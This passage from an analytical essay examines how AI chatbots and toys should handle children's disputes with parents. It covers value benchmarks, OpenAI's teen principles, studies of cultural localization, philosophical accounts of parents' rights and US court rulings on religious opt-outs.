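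KIDBench doesn't measure whether models favour obedience or independence, and no published test found so far does so with questions from children. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for fitting AI to the values of different groups, includes the question "Should children be taught to obey their parents without question?" Its sample answers range from a religious case for obedience to a warning that silent submission makes abuse easier to hide. This material is meant for calibrating the method and doesn't show what current models tell children.

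A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could write complaints like the one from the girl who has to walk her brother home, vary her age and country, and give the models the instructions that real products use. They would need separate scores for whether an answer helps her act on her own reasons and whether it steers her away from her father. Parents and children from each country should do at least some of the scoring.

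### Rules from a Chinese corpus

Another way to reveal a model's priorities is to make it choose between two rules that both sound right. For *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 257,609 short rules of conduct and sorted them under China's official "core socialist values". About a quarter of the initial collection came from two English-language sets of norms, which an AI model filtered to fit the Chinese framework. The rest came from Chinese material such as the newspaper *People's Daily* and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Forty trained reviewers checked 36,000 of the rules, and AI helped review the others.

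The researchers then used software to find pairs of rules on similar topics that seemed to contradict each other. For example, a rule about respecting a child's wishes could be paired with one about following parents' decisions. Another AI model turned each pair into five dilemmas, each with one answer for each rule and a third that fitted neither.

Wu and colleagues gave 10,998 of these dilemmas to 17 older models, and at least two models chose differently in 7,191 (65%) of them. A single model differing from the other 16 is enough to count as a split, so the 65% figure doesn't by itself show deep disagreement. If each model independently had a 6% chance of departing from a shared answer, about 65% of the dilemmas would still show a split. The figure also covers conflicts of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often models disagree about parents and children.

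The corpus represents an official framework rather than what Chinese parents want, and the researchers say that it shouldn't stand for the values of everyone in China. A toy maker would be mistaken to treat it as a guide to Chinese families, few of whom may think about everyday parenting in terms of core socialist values.

The corpus is more useful as evidence of how easily training can change a model's judgements. Wu and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 5,000 examples built around concrete rules, and its score on a Chinese test of moral judgement rose from 62.9% to 66.0%. When they built the examples from the names of values alone, the score fell to 53.1%. A Qwen model improved with both methods, but more with concrete rules. A company that wants a model to "respect family", say, may have to spell out what that means when a child is angry with a grandmother.

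### What developers write down

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes Under-18 Principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarises these principles in four commitments. ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, encourage offline relationships and trusted sources of help, treat "teens like teens", and be clear about what to expect.

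The principles treat parents mainly as allies. OpenAI encourages families to talk about AI, offers parental controls, and wants ChatGPT to take extra care when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. Most families would probably support that care when the secret involves drugs or self-harm. OpenAI gives less guidance on a secret boyfriend or a loss of faith, which some parents would consider dangerous and others private.

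OpenAI wants ChatGPT to avoid both talking down to teenagers and treating them as adults. That is sensible advice about tone, but it doesn't settle how much say a 16-year-old should have over her degree. The Model Spec's general outlook may settle it instead. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". For an adult, this mostly means that the model shouldn't be bossy, but it could make the model more likely to support a teenager in a dispute with her parents.

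The summary treats emotion mainly as a safety issue. It covers recognising distress, guiding people to professional care, and urging teenagers in immediate danger to contact emergency services. It gives no guidance on whether to respond to ordinary anger with coaching, calming or a reminder about respect, so the response probably depends on earlier training.

OpenAI consulted outside experts on the principles and names one reviewer of an early draft, the American Psychological Association. The association recommends that adults supervise young people's use of AI thoroughly and encourage "independent thinking and skills". Families disagree about how to balance the two. OpenAI describes the principles as grounded in developmental science, but its summary doesn't mention cultural differences in parenting. The only local adaptation the summary describes is a choice of helplines.

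The age range leaves out the youngest users, such as the three-year-olds who talk to OpenAI's chatbot through Gabbo and the seven-year-old who is angry with his grandmother. Principles for a 13-year-old's ChatGPT account can't apply to them unchanged, because a small child can't weigh advice or look up a helpline.

Some written examples show a clearer position on parents. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow written behaviour rules, includes a user whose parents have forbidden a party. The bad answer calls the parents control freaks and suggests sneaking out to establish independence. The better one suggests talking calmly with the parents and asking what worries them. Many parents would welcome this advice, which is close to Baumrind's authoritative style, but an authoritarian parent could object to the request for reasons. The answer also doesn't say what the child should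 do if the parents refuse to explain.

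## Should a model adapt to the child's country or language?

A company that doesn't want every child to hear the same advice can localize its model, which means changing the model's behaviour according to the user's country, language or community. It can do this in four main ways.

The easiest way to adapt a model to a child's country or language is through a cue in the prompt. The company can add a line such as "The child lives in Indonesia", or let the model respond to the language the child writes in. Either cue can draw only on what the model has already learned about Indonesia. The company can also keep a guide to local customs and insert the relevant passage before the child's message, a technique called retrieval. If a passage about elders is wrong, an editor can fix it in an afternoon.

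Fine-tuning, which means further training on local examples, can change the model's replies even when nothing in the conversation mentions Indonesia, but correcting a mistake means training the model again. The most expensive option is a separate national model, whose makers can choose their own training texts, raters and written rules.

### Telling the model where the child lives

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering seven languages and 13 countries. For each question, they measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the answers people had given in that country or language, first using an English prompt with no cue and then a prompt with one. The reduction in distance shows how far the cue moved the model towards those people.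 The table converts their averages into shares of the original distance, with a minus sign where the model moved away.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

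Some distance is unavoidable because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree, but language alone barely helped. GPT-5.4 moved about ten times as far towards a country's answers when asked to predict them as when the user mentioned being from there, so it has information about Egypt that it mostly doesn't use when an Egyptian asks a question. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should use this information, but a girl who says where she lives hasn't asked for her country's average opinion.

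The gains were also largest on conspicuous subjects such as belief in God. The list of qualities children should learn was just one of the 101 questions.

The models' information about countries is also patchy. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared four models' estimates with ratings of 150 everyday situations by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the ratings. The models' estimates of which societies were stricter about a given situation correlated with the ratings at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary behaviour such as talking, which is closer to what a child's quarrel with an elder involves. Using local languages improved the estimates modestly, but no model reproduced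 the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were very close to the ones they gave for the United States, but not especially close to the ones real Americans gave. The default therefore reflects the models' portrayal of America, which an American family may not recognise either.

### Giving the model a guide to local customs

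If a model knows too little about a country, a company could supply the missing facts. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well this works and found that it can go wrong. It used 9,261 situations from 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas, which is also a source for the cultural rules in KIDBench, another project led by Arif. In one situation, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, which the host should put aside to open later. Three fairly small models gave advice with different amounts of help, and two AI judges decided whether the advice fitted the documented custom.

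| What the prompt included | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country nor custom | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| The country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| The country and the true custom | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| The country and a false custom | 18% | 16% | 43% |

An accurate note about the local custom nearly solved the problem, but models given a false note produced fewer fitting answers than models given no information. Attributing the false custom to a guide to local customs cut the share of fitting answers to between 5% and 8%. When the user expressed doubt, the share rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen.

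The researchers also found that naming the United States changed the models' internal activity less than naming any other country did, which is further evidence that the models start from American assumptions. In Llama and Gemma, they then blocked the model's access to the false custom while it was writing. Where the model had answered correctly from the country's name alone, this restored the right answer 89% of the time in Llama and 86% in Gemma, so the false note had overridden the models' information without erasing it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) also found information about countries inside a model. A simple classifier reading the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B identified which of 22 countries a statement came from with a score of 53%, against 4.5% for guessing.

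Larger models may be less likely to accept false claims in retrieved text, and the prompts were all in English. But a toy company that uses retrieval should assume that the model will treat its guide as accurate. If the guide states that Indonesian children never question their elders, the model will probably repeat this to a seven-year-old, who is unlikely to challenge it.

### Local training and national models

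Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. When Arif and colleagues trained the models on correct answers for 67 countries, advice based on the country alone improved by 5 to 12 percentage points. But the models became even more likely to accept a false custom stated in the prompt, and gave fitting advice only 4% to 15% of the time in those cases. Adding training examples in which the model corrects a false custom raised this to between 85% and 92%, and the method worked about as well for eight countries left out of the training.

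The tradeoff was that the models followed true customs 5 to 7 points less often than before any training. The researchers warn that such a model could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. For example, a girl might explain that nobody in her family leaves the table before her grandfather, and the model might tell her that people in her country don't do that.

The choice of local examples also matters. *LKValues* (2026) surveyed 205 people in Sri Lanka in three languages, kept 40 values that a majority endorsed, and used them to build 150,000 training examples. About a quarter of Sri Lankans don't belong to the Sinhalese majority, so a value can win majority endorsement without their support. Some other training material can also overlook minorities because it is built on each country's most common survey answer. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*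 (2026) distinguishes such material from replies that people have endorsed.

Building a model locally doesn't guarantee a better fit. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at predicting how people in its own region had answered. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o matched or beat national models on fit with local norms. Human raters gave GPT-4o 5.0 for questions in Norwegian, compared with 1.8 for Nordic-Llama3-8B. Several of these national models are small, so their size may explain the results better than their origin does.

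Where a model is developed seems to affect the values it expresses. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models and found that each group reflected the values of the country where it was developed, while the language of the prompt generally made no significant difference. A country that develops its own model may therefore gain more control over the model's default values, but the model may not describe the country's families any more accurately.

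### What one model for everyone could erase

Localization is worth the trouble mainly because a single default could make parenting more alike across countries. If children in a hundred countries bring their quarrels to the same model, and its default resembles an imagined America, their parents will all face pressure to adopt those norms. Ways of raising children that few people write about could become rarer without anyone having judged them worse. A value pluralist should regret that, because families would lose decent alternatives. Researchers would also lose comparisons that help them learn what is good for children.

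The boy who is angry with his grandmother faces a more immediate risk. If the model's assumptions differ from those of every adult he knows, each reply gives him another reason to think his family is wrong, and he may start to hide his conversations or his feelings.

The clearest evidence of homogenization in material for children comes from stories. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. In their illustration, Mark stops for coffee in Chicago after baseball, Biren stops for tea in Bangalore after cricket, and both boys go back to return extra change. A program could almost always identify the nationality for which GPT-4o Mini had written a story. Once the researchers removed the 11% of words most closely tied to particular countries, it did no better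 than guessing. With those words removed, stories for different nationalities overlapped in four-word phrases 83% as much as stories for the same nationality did.

These were older models, and similar wording doesn't prove the stories teach the same values. Honesty about change may also be worth teaching everywhere. Nobody has yet measured whether chatbots are making families parent more alike.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, propose a more ambitious remedy, in which AI learns a community's values as a child does, by observing people. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's actions how much they seem to value each outcome. In their experiment, 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States played a cooking game. Players could give onions to a partner with a less convenient kitchen, but doing so lost them time and points. Latino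 players gave away 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White players 0.14. AI agents that learned from one group picked up its average generosity and applied it to a new task. Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, said a company could use this approach to fit a model to a culture before releasing it (University of Washington, 2025). The university adds that the method needs testing with more groups and with competing values.

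The comparison with a child only partly fits. A child learns from particular people, who may disagree about when it is acceptable to cry, whereas these agents learned a group average. Generosity varied far more within each group (standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21) than between them (a difference of 0.10). Players also gave more in the round after their partner had given them onions, so the method could attribute to culture a change caused by one minute of kindness. The agents would also pick up habits that people regret, such as the Hong Kong mothers' dismissive replies.

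People in different countries may also want different things from the machine itself. Lee and Sung (2012) asked 20 people in South Korea and 20 in the United States to picture their ideal home robot. Nine Koreans but only one American wanted it to tutor or look after children. A Korean hairdresser imagined a robot that would have "deep and emotional conversations" with her daughter but only carry out tasks for the hairdresser herself. On this evidence, a Korean company might reasonably build a more talkative companion for children than an American company would.

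A larger survey gives less support to that plan. *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (Lee and Šabanović, 2014) surveyed 73 Koreans, 46 Turks and 99 Americans. Koreans and Turks were again more willing to have a robot at home, averaging 4.0 and 3.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.8 for Americans. But only 15% of Koreans chose "teacher" as a suitable role, compared with 25% of Americans, a difference that could be due to chance. Both samples were small and unrepresentative, and the respondents were imagining robots years before chatbots could hold a conversation.

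### Whom a national version would leave out

A separate version for each country would preserve differences between countries but tend to homogenize parenting within each one. A single Nigerian version, for example, would give the same advice to Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba families, to Muslims and Christians, and to farmers and bankers.

Adapting to a child's country could also spread stereotypes. Bhatt and colleagues compared the words that marked a story as belonging to a country with a list of known stereotypes. For 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, the stereotypes they found were offensive on average. A company can't rely on a model to filter them out, since *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) found that models don't reliably adapt to cultural context when identifying stereotypes and tend to flag too many.

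Even an accurate description of parenting norms goes out of date, and norms can change quickly, as British adults' views on obedience did between 1990 and 2022. A model that learned about British parenting from older books and newspapers would misdescribe most British parents today. The 2026 audit claims that models' picture of Japan is also outdated, but that claim rests on faulty comparisons.

A rule that follows a country's majority view can still misfit many families. Suppose a toy company sells to 1,000 Nigerian families and writes a single rule for them. In the World Values Survey, 58% of Nigerian adults chose obedience, so a rule that gives it priority would suit 580 families and misfit 420. A rule that gives it no priority would misfit 580, so localizing would suit 160 more families.

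In Indonesia, 32% chose obedience, so a model that followed the majority would not prioritize it and would be a poor fit for 320 in every 1,000 families. If the company instead relied on Indonesian parents' reputation for strictness, the model would prioritize obedience and be a poor fit for 680.

These calculations treat each family as one adult. If two Nigerian parents formed their opinions independently, both would choose obedience in only 34% of homes (0.58 × 0.58), and the rule would conflict with at least one parent's choice in the other 66%. Couples often think alike, so the real share of homes with a conflict probably lies between 42% and 66%.

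A model also needs more than one rule. Suppose it has five, each of which suits 70% of families. If the same families were in the majority every time, 70% of families would be suited by all five rules. If opinions on the five matters were unrelated, only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, would be. Some mismatches would be mild, since an adult who leaves obedience off a list of five qualities may still value it. But a family that agrees with the national majority on everything could be quite unusual.

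Adapting to country or language works worst for migrant and mixed families. A girl in Berlin who writes in Turkish gives the model two cues that point to different countries. Her parents may still hold the views of the town they left 20 years ago, or they may have left partly to escape those views. If her father is German and her grandmother is Kurdish, no version of the model built around one country's values will fit the household.

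### Manners, customs and permission to disagree

Much of this trouble comes from adapting the substance of advice, such as whether a child may disagree with an elder. It is safer to adapt the form, which includes the language, the level of politeness, the examples and who counts as family. For instance, a maths problem can use rupees, and a reply to a boy whose grandmother is raising him shouldn't assume he can ask his mum and dad.

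Many people want a model to adapt its forms of address. When Lee and Šabanović asked whether a robot should address older adults respectfully, Koreans and Turks both averaged 3.7 out of 5, and Americans averaged 2.5. A child's country or language is also better evidence of how to speak politely than of what the family values. Nearly all Korean speakers know which forms of address are respectful, but people in the same country disagree widely about obedience. Mistakes in politeness are also easier to notice. If a toy addresses a grandfather too familiarly, somebody in the room will notice, but a child may absorb a wrong idea of what he is allowed to feel without anyone knowing.

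Local customs fall between the two. A child in Indonesia who asks what to do with a birthday present needs to know that people there usually open it later. The model can also tell a boy that older relatives may take open disagreement as rudeness, without telling him that he must agree with them. It could then suggest a respectful way to tell his grandmother that her remark hurt. The suggestion could vary from place to place, but he would be free to tell her in all of them.

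Adapting the form of speech isn't perfectly neutral, because respectful address expresses rank. A parent who wants children and adults to speak as equals might object to a model that requires it. A traditional parent might object that a boy who contradicts his grandmother in polite Korean is still contradicting her. Adapting form won't settle whether he may contradict her, but a company shouldn't decide that based on his country.

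OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) similarly says that localization may affect a model's language or tone but can't change "the substance or balance of facts presented". That protects facts, but whether a boy may contradict his grandmother isn't a factual question. The same document says that locally relevant AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", which seems to allow more than a change of tone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that localization shouldn't override any principle above the level of a "guideline" (a default that is relatively easy to change), except to comply with the law.

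### When a government sets the values

That exception matters because some governments have views on what AI should teach children. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold the "core socialist values" and to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on or addicted to generative AI. Its regulations on protecting minors online, in force since January 2024, encourage content that promotes those values, attachment to family and country, and good character. In December 2025, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike AI that called for training data reflecting the core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture.

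Other governments ask for less, or for something different. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots focuses on protecting minors from harm, for instance by requiring chatbots to remind them to take breaks. In Estonia, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows local curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI says governments regularly ask for systems adapted to their countries, not just translated.

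A company that follows China's rules would still have to decide how its model should answer a crying boy. Parents who accept all the core socialist values, which include patriotism, harmony and honesty, could disagree about what to say to him.

OpenAI promises to tell users whenever the law makes it remove or add information, and to say what kind of information and why. An adult could use such a notice to look for the information elsewhere, but a seven-year-old probably couldn't, and his parents may never see it.

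## What right do parents have to pass on their values?

If neither a government nor a national majority should decide what the boy hears about crying, his parents are the obvious people to ask. Nearly everyone accepts that parents may teach their children some of what they believe, but philosophers disagree about why. The reason matters for a chatbot because a right that comes from loving and raising a child might not extend to choosing what a product tells the child.

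### Keeping a child's options open

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued in a 1980 essay that children have a right to an open future. Some rights, such as voting, belong only to adults, but adults must hold them in trust for children until they are old enough to use them. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) repeats Feinberg's example of a child who can't walk yet. The child has a right to walk in the future, and anyone who cuts off the child's legs violates that right in advance. Feinberg thought that schooling that prepares a child for only one way of life also closes off later choices.

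This explains how parents can wrong a child who has no complaint and can't yet imagine a different life. Feinberg still expected parents to pass on their values "by example and precept", provided that school exposed the child to other influences.

Claudia Mills objected in *The child's right to an open future?* (2003) that no upbringing keeps every future open. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day misses many other activities, and one who tries a new hobby every term will probably never be a concert violinist. A child who grows up with cars and phones could move to an Amish farm at 20, but would lack the habits of someone who grew up on one. Adults therefore have to choose which options to protect, and aiming for "as many as possible" is little help because nobody can count a child's possible futures.

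Feinberg's defenders can answer that parents need only protect the options that matter most, such as being able to read, earn a living and leave. But then what parents owe depends mostly on which options are listed as important. In *No right to an open future*, Millum would drop the special right to an open future altogether, since the justified claims people make in its name rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. A test based on children's interests is also easier to apply to a chatbot, since a developer can't count the futures a reply leaves open to a boy but can ask whether it makes him less likely to seek help when he needs it.

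Feinberg's ideal requires real alternatives as well as willing action. Ebels-Duggan points out in *Featured Philosop-her* that Amish parents succeed only if their children come to live by Amish values of their own accord. In the psychologists' terms, these parents want volition without much independence. An article in *Philosophy Now* observes that parents who think exposure to other ways of life could deprive a child of eternal fulfilment will not see such exposure as neutral.

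### The parents' own convictions

William Galston, an American political theorist, gives more weight to the parents' lives. He is a value pluralist who holds that good and bad differ objectively, but that nobody can rank the many real goods on a single scale (Galston, 2004). In his view, states may act against great evils but may not force citizens into a single way of life.

In *Expressive liberty, moral pluralism, political pluralism*, Galston argues that liberal states must protect people's freedom to live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. He calls this expressive liberty, and he considers raising children in line with one's deepest commitments an essential part of it. A government that estranges children from their parents can replace many family traditions with one official culture. Galston accepts limits, such as a ban on raising children to be servile. But in *Parents,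 Government, and Children*, he doubts that children have a right to an open future and thinks parents' convictions should have some influence on what schools teach.

Parents' right to pass on their values is difficult to justify because a child is another person. Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, notes that nobody thinks he may raise someone else's child in his religion, and asks why he may raise his own child in it. Freedom of belief protects how people run their own lives, but a child has no realistic way to leave the family.

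This reply is weaker against Galston's concern for diversity than against his appeal to parents' self-expression, because the concern for diversity doesn't depend on treating children as a means for parents to express themselves. Families who make different mistakes may do less damage than a single authority that makes the same mistake with every child.

### What a loving relationship requires

Swift, a British political theorist, developed his own answer with the philosopher Harry Brighouse in their 2014 book *Family Values*. They first ask why children should be raised by parents instead of in well-run institutions, and answer that children need a few particular adults who both love them and have authority over them. Children learn self-control and empathy largely from people they admire and want to resemble.

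Such a relationship needs some spontaneity. Swift imagines an adult who follows an official child-rearing manual to choose the supper and the bedtime story, and doubts that a child could easily love and identify with that adult. Parents therefore need some freedom to act on their own judgement and to show their children what they care about. Children will pick up values as a result. *What Justifies the Family*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes Brighouse and Swift calling value-shaping "an inherent part" of the relationship.

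But parents have only the rights that their relationship with their child needs, so Swift distinguishes sharing a belief from steering a child towards it. A Christian father may take his daughter to church so that she knows who he is and what matters to him. He may hope that she comes to believe, but Swift thinks he goes beyond his role if he takes her in order to make her believe, even if he also protects her ability to decide for herself. His wish to share who he is also wouldn't justify requiring her to go every week for years.

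By contrast, Swift thinks parents ought to deliberately teach moral values such as honesty and respect for other people, because these concern what we owe to others. The boy's quarrel with his grandmother involves both kinds of value. Not saying hateful things about her is partly a matter of how to treat someone, but never crying is an ideal of character. If we apply Swift's distinction, the boy's father may insist on kindness and may let his son see him hold back tears, but he shouldn't try to raise a man who never cries. The same objection would apply to a mother who tries to raise an emotionally open man.

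Many parents would find this standard impossible to meet. Swift admits that a mother who believes her child faces damnation may be unable to love him openly without steering him, and that any solution to her case would involve some moral loss. His view also places the most restrictions on parents who don't value autonomy, who are the least likely to accept it.

Ferracioli (2015) argues in *Why the Family?* that the interests Brighouse and Swift rely on don't account for different cultural settings or different stages of the parent-child relationship. In response, Brighouse and Swift explained their views on how many adults may properly parent a child, children's autonomy, and relationships between parents and their grown children. Swift allows for more than one parent, "but not too many", and doesn't require a biological tie. So if the boy's grandmother is raising him, she may have a parent's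 rights too.

### Upbringing without a doctrine

The philosopher Matthew Clayton would restrict parents further. *What Parents May Teach their Children* (Franklin-Hall, 2019) traces Clayton's argument to the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought governments should justify their power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In his view, a state shouldn't base its laws on a "comprehensive doctrine", such as a religion or an ideal of personal character, because reasonable people disagree about these.

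Clayton argues that parents are in a similar position to the state. They can punish their children, the children didn't choose them, and their decisions affect a child's whole life. He concludes that parents shouldn't enrol children in contested doctrines, whether by baptising them or by deliberately instilling the beliefs. Liberals usually hold that a child must be free to leave a faith as an adult. Clayton thinks people should also decide for themselves whether to enter one. He sees this as a moral duty for parents and doesn't propose making it law, since enforcing it would require intolerable surveillance.

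Clayton (2025), in *Independence for Children*, holds that parents owe young children an upbringing based on reasons the children can later accept, whatever religious or ethical values they go on to hold. His best argument concerns the adult the child will become. A woman who rejects her parents' faith at 30 may feel that she is betraying them and her own childhood. She could have thought about the faith more freely if her parents hadn't tied their love and her early memories to it.

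Franklin-Hall replies that no upbringing is neutral. A small child soon asks why she must be fair when she doesn't want to be. A parent could stay neutral by answering that reasonable people disagree about the reasons, but that is unlikely to satisfy her. Any fuller answer draws on some view of where morality comes from and how it fits into a good life.

Children also absorb values that nobody teaches them. Franklin-Hall has seen preschoolers in Manhattan take an interest in the relative size of their apartments, because adults remark on it when they visit. He argues that parents who can foresee such influences and do nothing are still partly responsible for them, so a grown child can have as much reason to object to a hands-off upbringing as to a religious one.

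Clayton sees a moral difference between values that someone deliberately gave a child and values that arose by chance. Franklin-Hall answers that some people would rather have loving parents shape their values than leave them to chance. He is right that full neutrality is impossible, but some kinds of enrolment are much easier to undo than others. An adult who rejects her parents' faith may lose her family, which is a far greater loss than the afternoons spent on piano lessons she regrets.

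### Duties as part of a good life

Feinberg and Clayton both start with an individual who will one day choose a life, and ask what adults may do before then. Many Confucian and African philosophers start with relationships instead. On their view, when the ten-year-old gives up football to walk her little brother home, looking after him is part of what makes her own life go well. A chatbot that lists only what she gives up therefore misdescribes her interests.

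The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in a 1984 essay that, in much African thought, a child isn't born a full person but becomes one by taking on obligations to others. On this view, parents who teach duties to the family are helping their child become a full person, not narrowing her future. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, thought Menkiti gave the community too much authority. He agreed that relationships help make a person, but argued that people can judge their community's practices and reject some of them.

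Confucian texts put great weight on honouring parents, but they don't equate this with obedience. The *Analects* says that a son who thinks his parents are wrong should tell them so gently and remain respectful if they don't listen. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether obeying a father is enough to make a good son. Confucius is appalled and replies that a father who is about to do wrong needs a son who will argue with him. A Confucian could therefore encourage the boy to tell his grandmother that her remark hurt, but object to a chatbot telling him to ignore her.

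The main worry about relational views is who defines the duties. An eldest daughter may do most of the caring because older relatives decided long ago that daughters should, and it is convenient to tell her that this is part of her own good. Under Gyekye's version, she can call the arrangement unfair without denying that she owes her family something, while Menkiti's version gives her less basis for objecting. Gyekye's version is also closer to promotion of volition, which the evidence supports in hierarchical countries too.

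### What American courts have let parents refuse

The US Supreme Court has faced these disagreements mainly in cases about religion and school. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Old Order Amish parents wanted to take their children out of school after eighth grade, at about 14, but Wisconsin required attendance until at least 16. According to *The Accommodation Regime*, the parents said that both the lessons and the social life of high school conflicted with their faith, while the state defended the two extra years as a source of economic opportunity and civic values.

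The Supreme Court ruled for the parents in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. It emphasised that high school would take Amish teenagers away from their community at a formative age, when they had to learn its work and grow in their faith. This comes close to a relational account of what the teenagers needed. The justices also limited their ruling to religion, so a parent who rejected modern society on philosophical grounds, as Thoreau did, would not have had the same claim.

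Buss recounts in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* that Justice William O. Douglas partially dissented because the Court had focused on the parents' rights. He wanted to know whether the children themselves wished to attend high school. He wrote that a child who missed it might never become a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer.

Feinberg, surprisingly, thought that the Court had made no mistake. He believed that two more years of school would make only a small difference to a child but might decide whether the Amish survived as a group. Bandman finds this inconsistent with an open future, and asks how many teenagers who leave after eighth grade return for the later grades that college normally requires. Feinberg's own principle supports Bandman's objection, because a right held in trust for a child loses much of its point if the trustees may give it up to keep a community alive.

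*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) concerned much younger children. A Maryland school board had introduced storybooks with LGBTQ characters and at first let parents withdraw their children from those lessons. CBS News reports that the board ended the opt-outs in March 2023, saying that absences and alternative activities had made them unworkable. Religious parents sued, and the Supreme Court sided with them six to three. *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks* (Bomboy, 2025) explains that the Court granted a preliminary injunction because the parents were likely to win.

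According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a school can interfere with a religious upbringing either by making pupils affirm something contrary to their parents' beliefs or by putting them in a setting where they feel pressure to conform. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) states that courts must now apply heightened scrutiny when a government action substantially interferes with a child's religious development or poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs a parent wants to instil.

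Exposure to a contrary idea doesn't by itself meet this test. According to an analysis on SCOTUSblog, the Maryland case met it because the books were compulsory and carried moral messages, the pupils were young, and the board refused to excuse them. In a dissent quoted by Religion News Service, Justice Sonia Sotomayor still thought the majority had gone too far. She predicted chaos if schools had to give notice of every story that might touch on a parent's religion.

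In both cases, parents asked to withdraw their children from something. Neither the Amish in Wisconsin nor the parents in Maryland asked schools to promote their faith. The Constitution's protection of religious freedom restrains governments, not private firms, so parents couldn't use either ruling to make a toy company change its chatbot. If a public school required young pupils to use an AI tutor that taught moral lessons, parents could try to rely on *Mahmoud*, but judges might not extend a ruling about teachers and storybooks to AI.

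### When a company does the teaching

These philosophers and judges were arguing about parents, schools and governments, so any conclusion about chatbots is an inference. Swift comes closest to discussing AI. He asks readers to suppose that robots could raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better, and that someone proposed to ban parenting. He thinks many people would object because raising a child contributes so much to adults' lives. But his thought experiment is about who should raise children, and it doesn't address what a chatbot should say to a child who already has parents.

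Swift permits parents to influence their children's values because love requires parents to be open about themselves. A company has no such relationship with the boy, so Swift's reasoning doesn't extend to it. The boy learns something about his father when his father lets slip that he finds crying embarrassing, but from a toy's remarks about crying he learns at most about how the toy was trained.

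Clayton's rule of restraint is also more attractive for companies than for the parents he wrote it for. One of the main objections to it is that parents who hide their convictions become distant from their children, but a toy can avoid describing the ideal man without damaging a family bond.

His comparison with the state fits a toy only loosely, because a toy can't punish the boy and he can put it down. An AI tutor that his school requires is a closer match. Franklin-Hall's objection still applies to both, because "it's okay to cry" and "let's take three slow breaths" each favour some ideal of character. Franklin-Hall holds that having primary care of a child makes parents responsible for the influences they can foresee. A company doesn't have that role, but once its own tests show a consistent leaning, it can hardly treat that as an accident.

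### Keeping a value out and putting one in

A parent might ask a company to keep its own values out of the toy, so that the toy stops telling the boy what to think about crying. Or a parent might ask the company to have the toy teach him what his parents think. The table shows what each position seems to imply about these two requests.

| Starting point | Excluding the company's values | Enlisting the product |
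|---|---|---|
| Open future | Acceptable unless the child loses options that matter | Acceptable if other views still reach the child |
| Expressive liberty | A strong claim | Freedom to use a willing company, but a weak claim on an unwilling one |
| Family relationship | A strong claim against steering, but none to hide that people disagree | A weak claim, since the toy isn't the parent |
| No enrolment | A strong claim where the values are contested | No claim to have it teach a contested doctrine |
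| Duties to family | A strong claim if the product loosens family ties | Some claim, since raising children is shared work |

The claim to exclude is stronger on most of these views because it requires less of everybody else. The company only has to stop doing something, other families can keep the toy as it was, and the father can still teach his son whatever he likes. Software also avoids some of the trouble the Maryland board complained about. A teacher has to find another room and another activity for each pupil who leaves, while a chatbot can treat one child differently without the others noticing.

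When a parent enlists the toy to teach a value, the company has to say something it may think is wrong, to a child who may not realise whose opinion he is hearing. Swift's case for parents sharing their values doesn't cover this. If the toy tells a boy every evening that big boys don't cry, his father hasn't shared anything of himself, and the repetition is closer to the years of compulsory church that Swift rejects than to a first visit.

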